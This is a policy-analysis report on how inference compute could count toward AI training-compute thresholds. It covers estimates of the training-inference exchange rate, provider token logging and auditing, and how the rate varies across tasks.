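Inference that helps produce a model's weights belongs in training compute. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model tries a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

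This inference can make up most of the training compute. Erben and colleagues give figures for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate by search and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the total. The inference can also be a tiny share, as in AllenAI's Tülu 405B. One late training stage, which taught the model to favour the more useful of two answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a quarter of it inference, while training the original model had taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

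Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games qualify because they would be much less useful for training a different program. They would exclude the compute used to produce a set of worked solutions that any developer could reuse, although a recital of the AI Act suggests that it should be counted.

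Casper and colleagues would go much further and count everything a developer spends to produce the final system, including the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model that helped to teach it. They would exempt openly available resources, except perhaps those the same developer had recently released.

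In a combined formula, the broader count closes a loophole. A developer could run the 70-billion-parameter model at 10,000 times its usual inference on a million problems, keep the best answers and train a small model to give such answers with little inference. Producing the answers would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the larger model's original training. If the law treated the answers as reusable data, that compute would appear in neither the training nor the inference part of the formula.

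A broad count carries the opposite risk of counting the same operations twice. Suppose a developer uses 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, on the same servers that handle customers' requests. Ignoring smaller uses of compute, the training total is 9.5 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. But if the server logs also record the attempts as inference, a formula that adds training and inference compute gives 1.15 × 10^25, wrongly putting the model over the threshold.

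The multiplicative rule is less vulnerable because its inference term is the compute used for one task, not a running total. A regulator who estimated typical use from server logs would still need to exclude the training attempts, which could be much longer than ordinary answers.

The same compute can also count toward two models. If a company trains model B on answers that model A gave to customers, the inference is deployment compute for A and, under a broad count, training compute for B. This is acceptable when the regulator judges each model separately, since the compute served both purposes, but adding A and B together for a company total would count it twice. Erben and colleagues similarly say that when merged models share a base, developers should count the base's training only once.

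The threshold also needs a rule for compute used in testing. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for threats to national security, so that the law does not punish them for being careful. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety training because it can also improve a model's capabilities. Their objection is weaker for a plateau test, which does not change the model's parameters.

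### What providers already record

Providers count tokens on every request because they charge for them. Ansari's September 2026 survey examines documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail, and documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service more briefly. Each Anthropic response includes separate counts for input, output and reasoning tokens, and for input saved to or read from a cache. OpenAI and Google return usage data too. Ansari rates this kind of accounting as currently deployable, meaning that the technology is in commercial use. The rating does not mean that the accounting would stand up to a dishonest provider.

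The cache counts matter a great deal for agents, because an agent may send the model the whole record of its work on each call. If the agent in the table adds 20,000 tokens to the record each time, its 50 calls contain 25.5 million tokens, of which only 1 million are new. A cache keeps the results of earlier processing so that the model doesn't have to process the old tokens again. A regulator who multiplied every token in the log by the compute per token would overstate the inference compute by a factor of about 25 and, at a k of 0.7, the training-equivalent compute by a factor of nearly 10. Cached text still takes some compute, since the model has to relate each new token to it.

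The logs do not include compute per token, and developers of closed models rarely publish the details outsiders would need to estimate it. Ansari found that providers' systems for running mixture-of-experts models generate data on which parts of the network each request uses, but none of the providers shares it. None reports energy use per request either.

This gap matters less for some formulas. If the baseline is an ordinary request to the same model, the rule depends only on the ratio I / I0, and the compute per token cancels out. A task of 27,000 tokens is 27 times a baseline of 1,000 tokens whether the model has 7 billion active parameters or 700 billion. The compute per token doesn't cancel out for very long texts, where each token takes more compute, or for tasks that use several models of different sizes. When the regulator needs the absolute amount, an exponent below 1 reduces the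 error. If the estimate of compute per token is off by a factor of 2, the training-equivalent compute is off by a factor of 1.6.

Erben and colleagues prefer hardware records for measuring training compute, but they note that nobody can currently measure how much of a shared chip each process uses. This would make the records less useful for deployment, because a provider's servers handle many customers at once, whereas a training run can have exclusive use of its chips for months. Chip-hours can therefore give a rough total over all users, but they are of very little use for estimating the compute behind one task.

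### Who can see a whole task

No single company necessarily has all the information that a per-task measure needs.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Tokens per request, compute per token | Which requests belong to one task |
| Company running an agent on someone else's model | All the calls in a task | Compute per token |
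| Cloud company renting out chips | Number of chips and hours | The task, and often the model |
| Person running open weights at home | Almost everything | Nothing important, but nobody else sees it |

A developer can link requests from the same account, but a customer may use several accounts or divide a task among several providers. Logs also expire. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator reconstructing a task from six months ago might have only billing records, which may not show which requests belonged to that task.

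An agent company's customers are often less able to measure compute than the developer is. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that users of agent services cannot check how many calls a service makes. The agent company knows the number of calls but usually has to guess how much compute each one uses.

Casper and colleagues address a similar problem in development, when a company uses a closed model from an outside provider. They would let the company make reasonable estimates from what it knows and the market price of compute, as long as it explains them in an itemised report that auditors can check. An agent company could make similar estimates from its bills. At Gemini 4 Neon's launch price of $3 per million input tokens, $30 buys 10 million input tokens. But EconoTimes notes that prices depend on whether the customer sends or receives the tokens and on how the provider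 caches them, so the company could get at best a range from its bill. Casper and colleagues also suggest separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because a company always knows what it paid for outside services, even when it doesn't know how much compute they used.

Their proposal covers model development, and the exemption for open resources would not work well for deployment. Open weights may be free to download, but someone who runs them 10,000 times on one problem is using their own compute, which a combined formula is meant to count.

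When a model's weights are open, there may be no log of its use outside the user's own machine. Ansari's ratings are for large commercial providers, and the survey treats open weights and consumer hardware as a gap in coverage. At least for open models, this is a good reason to prefer the plateau, which the developer can test before release, to any measure of actual use.

### Checking the reports

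Where logs exist, a regulator still has to know whether they are accurate. Most research on this takes the customer's point of view, because providers often charge for reasoning that they hide. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* describes how a provider can cheat by reporting more tokens than the model wrote or by padding the reasoning with useless text. Padding uses real compute, so even an accurate count would overstate how much the model gained from its reasoning.

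*CoIn* (2025) proposes an outside auditor who checks fingerprints of the hidden tokens, stored in a structure that makes tampering easier to detect, and tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. In experiments, this method detected inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents PALACE, a system trained to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and answer alone. The paper argues that cryptographic signatures offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process, because the provider can sign a false count.

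A compute threshold would reverse the incentive, because a provider near the threshold would want to report too few tokens. *CoIn*'s detection rate is for counts that are too high, so it may not apply to underreporting. PALACE might adapt more easily because it produces its own estimate, which an auditor could use to check for both overreporting and underreporting. Bills would also help, because a provider that charged a customer for 50,000 reasoning tokens would struggle to convince a regulator that the model used only 5,000. But this check fails for flat-rate subscriptions and for a company's internal use, where nobody pays by the token.

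Stronger proof would have to come from hardware or mathematics. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that can certify which code it ran. Ansari thinks providers could offer this for inference within two or three years, since Google already sells it for other computing, though not for requests to Gemini. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, but Ansari expects them to take five to ten years. Neither would show that two separate requests were part of the same task. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

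## How is the exchange rate measured, and what values have been found?

To measure k, a researcher needs two systems that do equally well on a task, one with more training compute and the other with more inference compute. The rate is the gap in training divided by the gap in inference, with both gaps in orders of magnitude:

k = log(C_large / C_small) / log(I_small / I_large)

"Large" and "small" refer to the models with more and less training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs 20 times as much inference compute per task to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The training gap is 1 order of magnitude and the inference gap is 1.3 orders of magnitude, so k is 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

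On a graph with inference compute on the horizontal axis and training compute on the vertical axis, where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase, an equal-performance curve slopes downward from left to right. The steepness of that slope is k. If the curve is a straight line, k is the same everywhere, as the multiplicative rule assumes up to the plateau.

Real curves bend, so k varies along them. Suppose the first tenfold increase in inference replaces a factor of 8 in training, the next a factor of 3 and the one after that a factor of 1.3. Over the whole range, three orders of magnitude of inference replace 1.5 orders of magnitude of training, so the average k is 0.5. The local k, which is the slope over a short stretch of the curve, falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP runs at ten times the baseline inference, a regulator using the average k would count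 it as 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is under the European threshold of 10^25, although the model performs like one trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At very high inference, the formula instead overstates the effect of inference.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a bend. It analyses a simple mathematical model in which extra attempts help more as training increases, until the effect levels off. A slope measured on lightly trained systems may therefore not hold for heavily trained ones.

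### Fixing the score

The most direct method is to pick a target score and find how much inference compute each model needs to reach it. The researcher runs each model at several levels of inference and plots its score against the logarithm of the compute. Few runs hit the target score exactly, so the researcher draws a line between the nearest points on either side and reads off the compute where the line crosses the target. The researcher then puts the two readings into the formula above.

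Noise in the scores matters most where the curves are flat. If ten times more inference adds only 3 points to a score, an error of 1 point shifts the inference reading by a third of an OOM, or a factor of about 2.2. A high target score can also be a problem, because the smaller model may plateau below it. No amount of inference then makes up for the missing training, and k is undefined.

### Two models at two settings

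Four results are enough for a rough estimate. The researcher runs a small and a large model, each with low and high reasoning effort, and calculates:

training slope = (large model's score − small model's score) / OOM of extra training

inference slope = (score at high effort − score at low effort) / OOM of extra inference

k = inference slope / training slope

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) sets up this grid for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. gpt-oss-120b had about nine times as much training compute, a gap of 0.95 orders of magnitude.

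In an invented example, a small model scores 40 at low effort and 50 at high effort, a large model scores 55 and 63, and high effort uses ten times as many tokens. The training slope is 15.7 points per OOM at low effort and 13.6 at high effort. The inference slope is 10 for the small model and 8 for the large one. k ranges from 0.51 to 0.73, depending on which slopes we combine.

In practice the spread can be much wider. Ruiloba Portilla compares the two models' inference slopes but doesn't calculate k. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's slope was 5.15 times the smaller one's. If both models had the same training slope, k would be about five times as high for the larger model, so a single k couldn't describe both.

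### Equal compute

Researchers can also hold inference compute equal and compare the scores. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives every model the same inference budget. Larger models use more compute per token, so a model with half the parameters gets twice as many attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compares Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model had nearly nine times as much training compute, and the smaller one can make nearly nine attempts for each attempt by the larger. The smaller model always solved more problems on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and on MiniF2F, a test of formal proofs. The larger model almost always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive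 programming problems.

When the smaller model performs better with equal inference compute, k has no sensible value, because the larger model has used more training compute without saving any inference compute and the points don't lie on a downward-sloping curve. The result also depends on how one counts success. Brown and colleagues count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is fair for proofs that a computer can check but lenient for word problems.

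A researcher could find k by testing many ways to split the same total compute between training and inference and seeing which performs best. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that when a developer reaches a given performance with the smallest possible total, the ratio of inference to training equals k. If k is 0.5, the best split of 300 zettaFLOP (3 × 10^23 FLOP) is 200 for training and 100 for inference. An even split wastes compute, because a developer starting from 150 and 150 could raise training by 0.1 OOM, cut inference by 0.2 OOM and get the same performance from a total of 283 zettaFLOP.

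Inference compute here is the total over all tasks. With a fixed number of tasks, using ten times as much per task also multiplies the total by ten, so the slope is the same for both measures.

Epoch AI assumes a value for k and predicts how companies will divide their compute. Inferring k from how they actually divide it gives an estimate too weak to use in a law. Epoch AI cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A modern language model trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute as a generated one. A year of inference therefore took about 1.2 times as much compute as one training run, which would make k 1.2 if OpenAI had divided its compute perfectly. But counting two years of use would double the estimate, and OpenAI could not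 have known the demand in advance.

### From Hex to programming contests

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of search. Jones then rated 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training through about 700 million matches.

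On the largest board, nine cells by nine, Jones then varied how much the networks searched during play, from 1 position to 512. For each playing strength, Jones calculated the least training compute needed at each level of search. Ten times more training made up for about 15 times less search, so k is 1 / log 15, or 0.85. The trade-off was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes until the search shrank to a single position.

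This is good evidence that k can stay roughly constant over a couple of orders of magnitude. But the largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, one hundred-millionth of the European threshold, and the same value of k may not apply to language models.

Jones had expected compute to be worth much less during play than in training, and was surprised that it could so easily replace training. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position. This also helps explain why one operation at inference can replace billions in training when we count inference for a single task.

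For language models, the best-known early figure comes from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. It writes up to a million programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests and submits no more than ten. Pistillo and Villalobos infer from its results that ten times more samples have the same effect as five times more training compute, which gives k = 0.70. They label the chart as a mathematics benchmark, but AlphaCode solves programming problems.

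The solve rates in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) allow a rough check. One model had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 590 billion tokens. Another had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.25 trillion. By the usual estimate, the larger model used 17 times as much training compute, a gap of 1.22 OOM. On the same validation problems:

- With 10,000 samples per problem, the small model solved 17.3 percent.
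- With 1,000 samples per problem, the large model solved 16.9 percent.

Ten times as many samples thus made up for 17 times less training, which gives a k of 1.2. But each sample from the large model takes about 7.9 times as much compute, so the small model used only 1.3 times as many FLOP for inference. If we count inference in FLOP instead of samples, k rises to 12. The formula divides by the inference gap, so k becomes very large and unstable when that gap is close to zero.

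For the same two models, k is lower at a higher score. The large model solved 22.6 percent with 10,000 samples. The small model solved 21.5 percent with 100,000 samples and 24.2 percent with a million, so it would need about 260,000 to match the large model. That is 26 times as many samples and 3.2 times as many FLOP, which lowers k to 0.87 in samples and 2.4 in FLOP. These values are uncertain, because an error of 1 percentage point in the small model's score could put k in FLOP anywhere between 1.4 and 9.

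AlphaCode's larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples, so the small model fell further behind. Brown and colleagues instead found that, within a family of models, the curves of problems solved against samples had similar shapes and were only shifted sideways, so a smaller model needed about the same multiple of the larger model's samples at every score. If that held generally, k would be steady when measured in samples. Pistillo and Villalobos read the same experiments as showing that 3 OOM more inference is worth more than 2 OOM of training, or a k of at least 0.67.

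The measured value of k also depends on how well the larger model was trained. AlphaCode's largest model, with 41 billion parameters, had 3.7 times as much training compute as the 8.7-billion-parameter one, but with 1,000 samples both solved 16.9 percent of problems. DeepMind had stopped training the larger model early because of limited resources. Measuring k against a poorly trained large model would make inference look like a better substitute for training than it is.

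### Villalobos and Atkinson's five techniques

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares five techniques and gives the widest span over which each allows training and inference compute to be traded for each other. Epoch AI reproduces the results.

Repeated sampling has the longest range when answers are easy to check. Up to 6 OOM of inference can then replace 3 OOM of training, an average k of 0.5. When answers are hard to check, at most 1.45 OOM of inference can replace 1 OOM of training, a k of 0.69. With tree search of the kind used in board games, up to 1.6 OOM of inference can replace 1.6 OOM of training, a k of 1, but the range suddenly shrinks to almost nothing as play approaches perfection.

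Two techniques change the model itself. A developer can prune it, which exchanges about 1 OOM of training for 1 OOM of inference, or can train a smaller model on more data, which takes up to 1.2 OOM of extra training and saves 0.7 OOM of inference, so k is 1.7. The rates for repeated sampling and search, from 0.5 to 1, are more relevant to a formula that counts inference per task, because the developer prunes or chooses a smaller model before release, and nobody can undo those choices later by running the model for longer.

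The table gives no value for the remaining technique, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models in 2023 generally either used it or did not, so Villalobos and Atkinson could not vary the amount of reasoning smoothly. This is now a serious gap, because long reasoning has become the usual way to use more inference compute on a problem.

Villalobos and Atkinson conclude that each technique can save about 1 OOM of either training or inference in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. This puts k below 1 when saving training requires extra inference, and above 1 when saving inference requires extra training. Both can hold because the curve is shallow where inference is high and steep where it is low. In their diagrams, they mark a trade as efficient as long as the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1, so the local k could vary from about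 0.17 to 6 within a single span.

Later writers often round k to 1. Epoch AI does so by dropping the "somewhat more than". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) does the same when it says that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. The rounding makes little difference to Epoch AI's question about budgets, where a k of 0.7 would give training 59 percent of the compute instead of 50. It matters far more for a threshold, because at 10,000 times the baseline, a k of 1 multiplies training compute by 10,000 and a k of 0.7 by only 631.

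Ord's range of 3 to 10 times more pre-training, or a k between 0.48 and 1, comes from the same analysis. Ord's earlier essay, which proposed a weight of 0.7, also cites Jones. Pistillo and Villalobos take their ranges from Villalobos and Atkinson too. Because these papers draw on overlapping sources, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

### The estimate from GPQA Diamond

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis uses newer models and covers long reasoning. It came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla wanted to know whether extra inference would let developers get around such a limit.

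The data combine public test results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and divided the runs on each test into eight bands by number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla then averaged the ten best scores for each combination of bands. These averages form one curve of score against tokens for each band of training compute.

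On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Ruiloba Portilla read off the number of tokens at which the curves reached a score of 70 percent. Models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These counts appear to be totals for the whole test, which doesn't affect the ratio as long as every model answers the same questions. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that using 1 OOM less training compute requires roughly 1.4 OOM more inference compute, a k of 0.71.

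The token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 OOM rather than 1.4. A gap of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25, and the smaller models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. Perhaps somebody read the 14.4 as 1.4 OOM. With the correct logarithm, k is 0.86, almost the same as Jones's value for Hex, though probably by coincidence.

Token counts also differ from FLOP counts, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Under the square-root rule for compute-optimal models, a model trained with a tenth of the compute uses 3.2 times less compute per token, so using 14.4 times as many tokens takes only 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. This makes k about 1.5.

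This correction can be written as a general rule:

1 / k in FLOP = 1 / k in tokens − s

The exchange rate s is the number of OOMs by which compute per token falls when training compute falls by one OOM. For compute-optimal models, s is 0.5, so compute per token scales with the square root of training compute. But many real models are far from compute-optimal. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter instead of the compute-optimal 20 or so. A compute-optimal model with the same training budget would have about 77 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many, so the square-root rule would greatly overstate the compute that Llama 3 8B uses per token.

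The two gpt-oss models have 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger one uses about 1.4 times as much compute per token, though it had nine times as much training compute. This gives an s of 0.16. If the models in the GPQA comparison had the same s, k would be 1.0 in FLOP. If they resembled Llama 3 8B and 70B, which were trained on the same amount of data, s would be 1 and k would be 6.3. The same pair of token counts can therefore give a k from 1.0 to 6.3 in FLOP, depending on the models' sizes. A better estimate would need each model's active parameter count.

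The training gap is uncertain too. Each band is half an OOM wide, so models in bands that start 1 OOM apart could differ by as little as 0.5 OOM or as much as 1.5. Even if the training estimates for closed models were exact, k in tokens could be between 0.43 and 1.3. The curves also join different models at different token counts. A model in the highest token band may be newer or better designed than one in the lowest, so part of the apparent gain from inference may come from other improvements.

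On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about 1 OOM more tokens to match models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, which gives a k of about 1 when inference is measured in tokens. Scores flattened on every test as the number of tokens rose, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. The analysis does not include repeated attempts, which could extend the range.

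Ord worries that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27 if its inference compute rose 10,000-fold. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the exchange rate and diminishing returns slightly weaken this worry, but the exchange rate does not. At 1.4 OOM of inference per OOM of training, the increase would make the model perform like one trained with about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, just short of Ord's figure. At the corrected rate of 1.16, the equivalent would be 2.8 × 10^27. Only the plateau that Ord already allows for would keep the model well below 10^27.

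### The estimates side by side

The table shows each estimate converted to k. Where a source gives only a summary for several systems, the table lists the technique or type of task instead of individual systems.

| Source | Date | System and task | Inference added (OOM) | Training replaced (OOM) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 2021 | AlphaZero networks, Hex | 1.18 | 1 | 0.85 |
| *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, as read by Pistillo and Villalobos | 2022 | AlphaCode, programming contests, in samples | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
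| Same data, recalculated at about 17% solved | 2022 | 1.1 and 8.7 billion parameters | 1 in samples, 0.10 in FLOP | 1.22 | 1.2 or 12 |
| Same data, recalculated at 22.6% solved | 2022 | 1.1 and 8.7 billion parameters | 1.41 in samples, 0.51 in FLOP | 1.22 | 0.87 or 2.4 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 2023 | Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 2023 | Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1.45 | 1 | 0.69 |
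| Villalobos and Atkinson | 2023 | Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 2023 | Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 2023 | Smaller model, more training data | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Brown and colleagues, as read by Pistillo and Villalobos | 2024 | Repeated sampling, programming | 3 | more than 2 | more than 0.67 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 2025 | Most capabilities | 2 to 3 | about 2 | 0.67 to 1 |
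| Pistillo and Villalobos | 2025 | Mathematics and coding | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Ord | 2025 | General estimate | 1 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as reported | 2026 | Many models, GPQA Diamond, in tokens | 1.4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Same token counts, corrected | 2026 | GPQA Diamond, in tokens | 1.16 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Same, with compute-optimal model sizes | 2026 | GPQA Diamond, in FLOP | 0.66 | 1 | 1.5 |
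| Ruiloba Portilla | 2026 | Long documents, in tokens | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

Most values lie between 0.5 and 1, but the rows are not independent. Several are based on AlphaCode, which Villalobos and Atkinson also use as their example of repeated sampling, with 1.5 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training. Rows that cover wide spans tend to have lower averages than those that cover short ones. Curves that bend would produce this pattern, although differences between tasks could contribute.

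Most of the values above 1 come from counting inference in FLOP when the two models differ in size, so they don't mean that regulators should give more credit for long reasoning. A formula that measures inference as a multiple of the same model's baseline doesn't depend on compute per token, so it needs the token-based k. In the GPQA example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 14.4 times its baseline number of tokens then counts as 10^25 FLOP, which matches the comparison behind the example. If a regulator used the FLOP-based value of 1.5 instead, the model would count as about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times too much.

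## Is the exchange rate the same for different tasks?

The exchange rate almost certainly differs between tasks. Roughly, k is the gain from ten times more inference divided by the gain from ten times more training, and both gains depend on the task. If a question requires an obscure fact that the model never learned, longer reasoning won't supply it but training on more data might, so k is close to zero. A logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so longer reasoning can help much more.

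### Tasks with a reliable check

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and somebody can tell for certain whether an attempt is right. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance that at least one of n attempts is right = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of success and 500 attempts give 99 percent.

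When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × p, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many attempts. If ten times more training multiplies p by g, then g times as many attempts would have the same effect, so k is 1 / log(g) when inference is measured in attempts. This makes k 1.4 on a task where the extra training raises p fivefold and 0.5 on one where it raises p a hundredfold, so exchange rates can be very different even between tasks with perfect checks.

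Real tests mix problems of very unequal difficulty, which slows the gains from repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of programming-contest problems with one attempt each. If it had a 0.02 percent chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts at each would solve 86 percent. It actually solved 7.1 percent, because it had almost no chance on most problems.

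The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the contest problems with 10,000 attempts at each, so sampling did not replace any training. But on the mathematics test MATH, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27 percent of problems with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000. Some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted.

### Tasks without one

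If nobody can check the answers, the simplest way for the system to choose among them is a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p. As votes are added, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. With 101 votes, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if p is 0.6 and about 2 percent of the time if p is 0.4. If there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common.

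In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) analyse tests that mix easy and hard questions. Suppose 60 percent of the questions are easy, with a p of 0.8, and the rest are hard, with a p of 0.4.

| Samples per question | Majority vote is right | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 90.9% |
| 7 | 69.6% | 98.9% |
| 101 | 60.8% | nearly 100% |

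Voting is most accurate with seven samples, close to the 7.4 that Chen and colleagues' formula gives. With more samples, accuracy falls toward 60 percent, the share of easy questions, which is below the accuracy of a single answer. If a better-trained model scores 75 percent, this model can't match it with any number of votes, so k is undefined. With a perfect checker, two samples per question would be enough to match it. Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice physics questions.

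In Brown and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with voting levelled off instead of falling. When they raised the number of samples from Llama 3 8B on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when the system had to pick an answer, by voting or with a model trained to score answers, this hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best.

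### Checkers that make mistakes

Many tasks fall between these two cases, because a checker exists but sometimes accepts a wrong answer. Programmers' tests, for instance, can miss bugs. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being right and a chance q of being wrong but passing anyway. If right answers always pass and the system keeps trying until something does, then:

chance that the accepted answer is right = p / (p + q)

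The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If p is 10 percent and q is 5 percent, the system can never do better than 67 percent on that problem, however much compute it uses.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models making repeated attempts at two sets of programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests, then used a much more thorough set of tests to find out which of those programs worked. Weaker models more often wrote faulty programs that passed the standard tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they also applied a penalty for each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

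The models are old, but the formula also applies to new ones. A better model might have a lower q with the same checker, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises people who rely on automated checks for safety decisions to re-measure the checker's error rates whenever the model changes. A regulator who estimates plateaus would need to do the same.

### Snell's comparison with a larger model

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far extra inference could replace a bigger model. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 MATH problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers, and a scoring model to judge each step of a solution so that a search could drop unpromising lines of reasoning. With the best settings for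 each difficulty level, these methods needed as little as a quarter of the compute used by taking many samples and keeping the highest-scoring one.

They compared the result with a single answer from a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data. The larger model therefore used about 14 times as much training compute, or 1.15 OOM more. To keep the total compute equal, the smaller model could use everything it saved on inference. The size of that allowance depends on R, the number of tokens the model generates in service divided by the number it trained on:

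inference allowance, as a multiple of one answer = 14 + (3 × 13) / R

| R | Inference allowance | k if the smaller model just matches the larger one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 0.48 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 0.64 |
| 22 | 16 times | 0.96 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, divides 1.15 by the allowance in orders of magnitude (OOM). If the smaller model wins, k is at least the result.

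On easy questions, the smaller model generally did better even at the highest R, so k was about 1 or more. On the hardest questions, extra inference made little difference and the larger model did better, so k was probably below 0.48. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one. k may therefore have varied by a factor of two or more within a single mathematics test.

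R matters more to a developer than to a regulator. When R is low, the developer has served few tokens, so the compute saved on training allows more compute for each question. But someone who wants help with one dangerous task can use 258 times the usual amount of compute on it, whatever R is.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) again found that the best way to use extra inference compute depends on the difficulty of the problem, as well as on the model and the scoring model. With the best method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a much larger difference in size than the factor of 14 in the earlier study.

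There is also some theory to explain why k would be lower on hard tasks. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, study a simplified model that learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt. Their limit on the error shrinks as the following quantity grows:

reasoning steps × log(1 + n / (1 + H))

Here n is the number of examples in each training prompt, and H measures hardness, which is high when a task needs a skill that is weak in the data. If a developer cuts n from 900 to 100, the model needs 3.3 times as many steps to keep the same limit on the error when H is 99, and 6.7 times as many when H is 999. The same saving in training therefore takes more inference on the harder task. If a skill is largely missing from the training data, extra steps can increase the error.

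### The gpt-oss models

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b covers a wider range of tasks. The larger model, trained with about nine times as much compute, scored higher on every benchmark but did not always gain more from extra tokens. Its slope was 5.15 times the smaller model's on SciCode, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well agents use tools in customer service.

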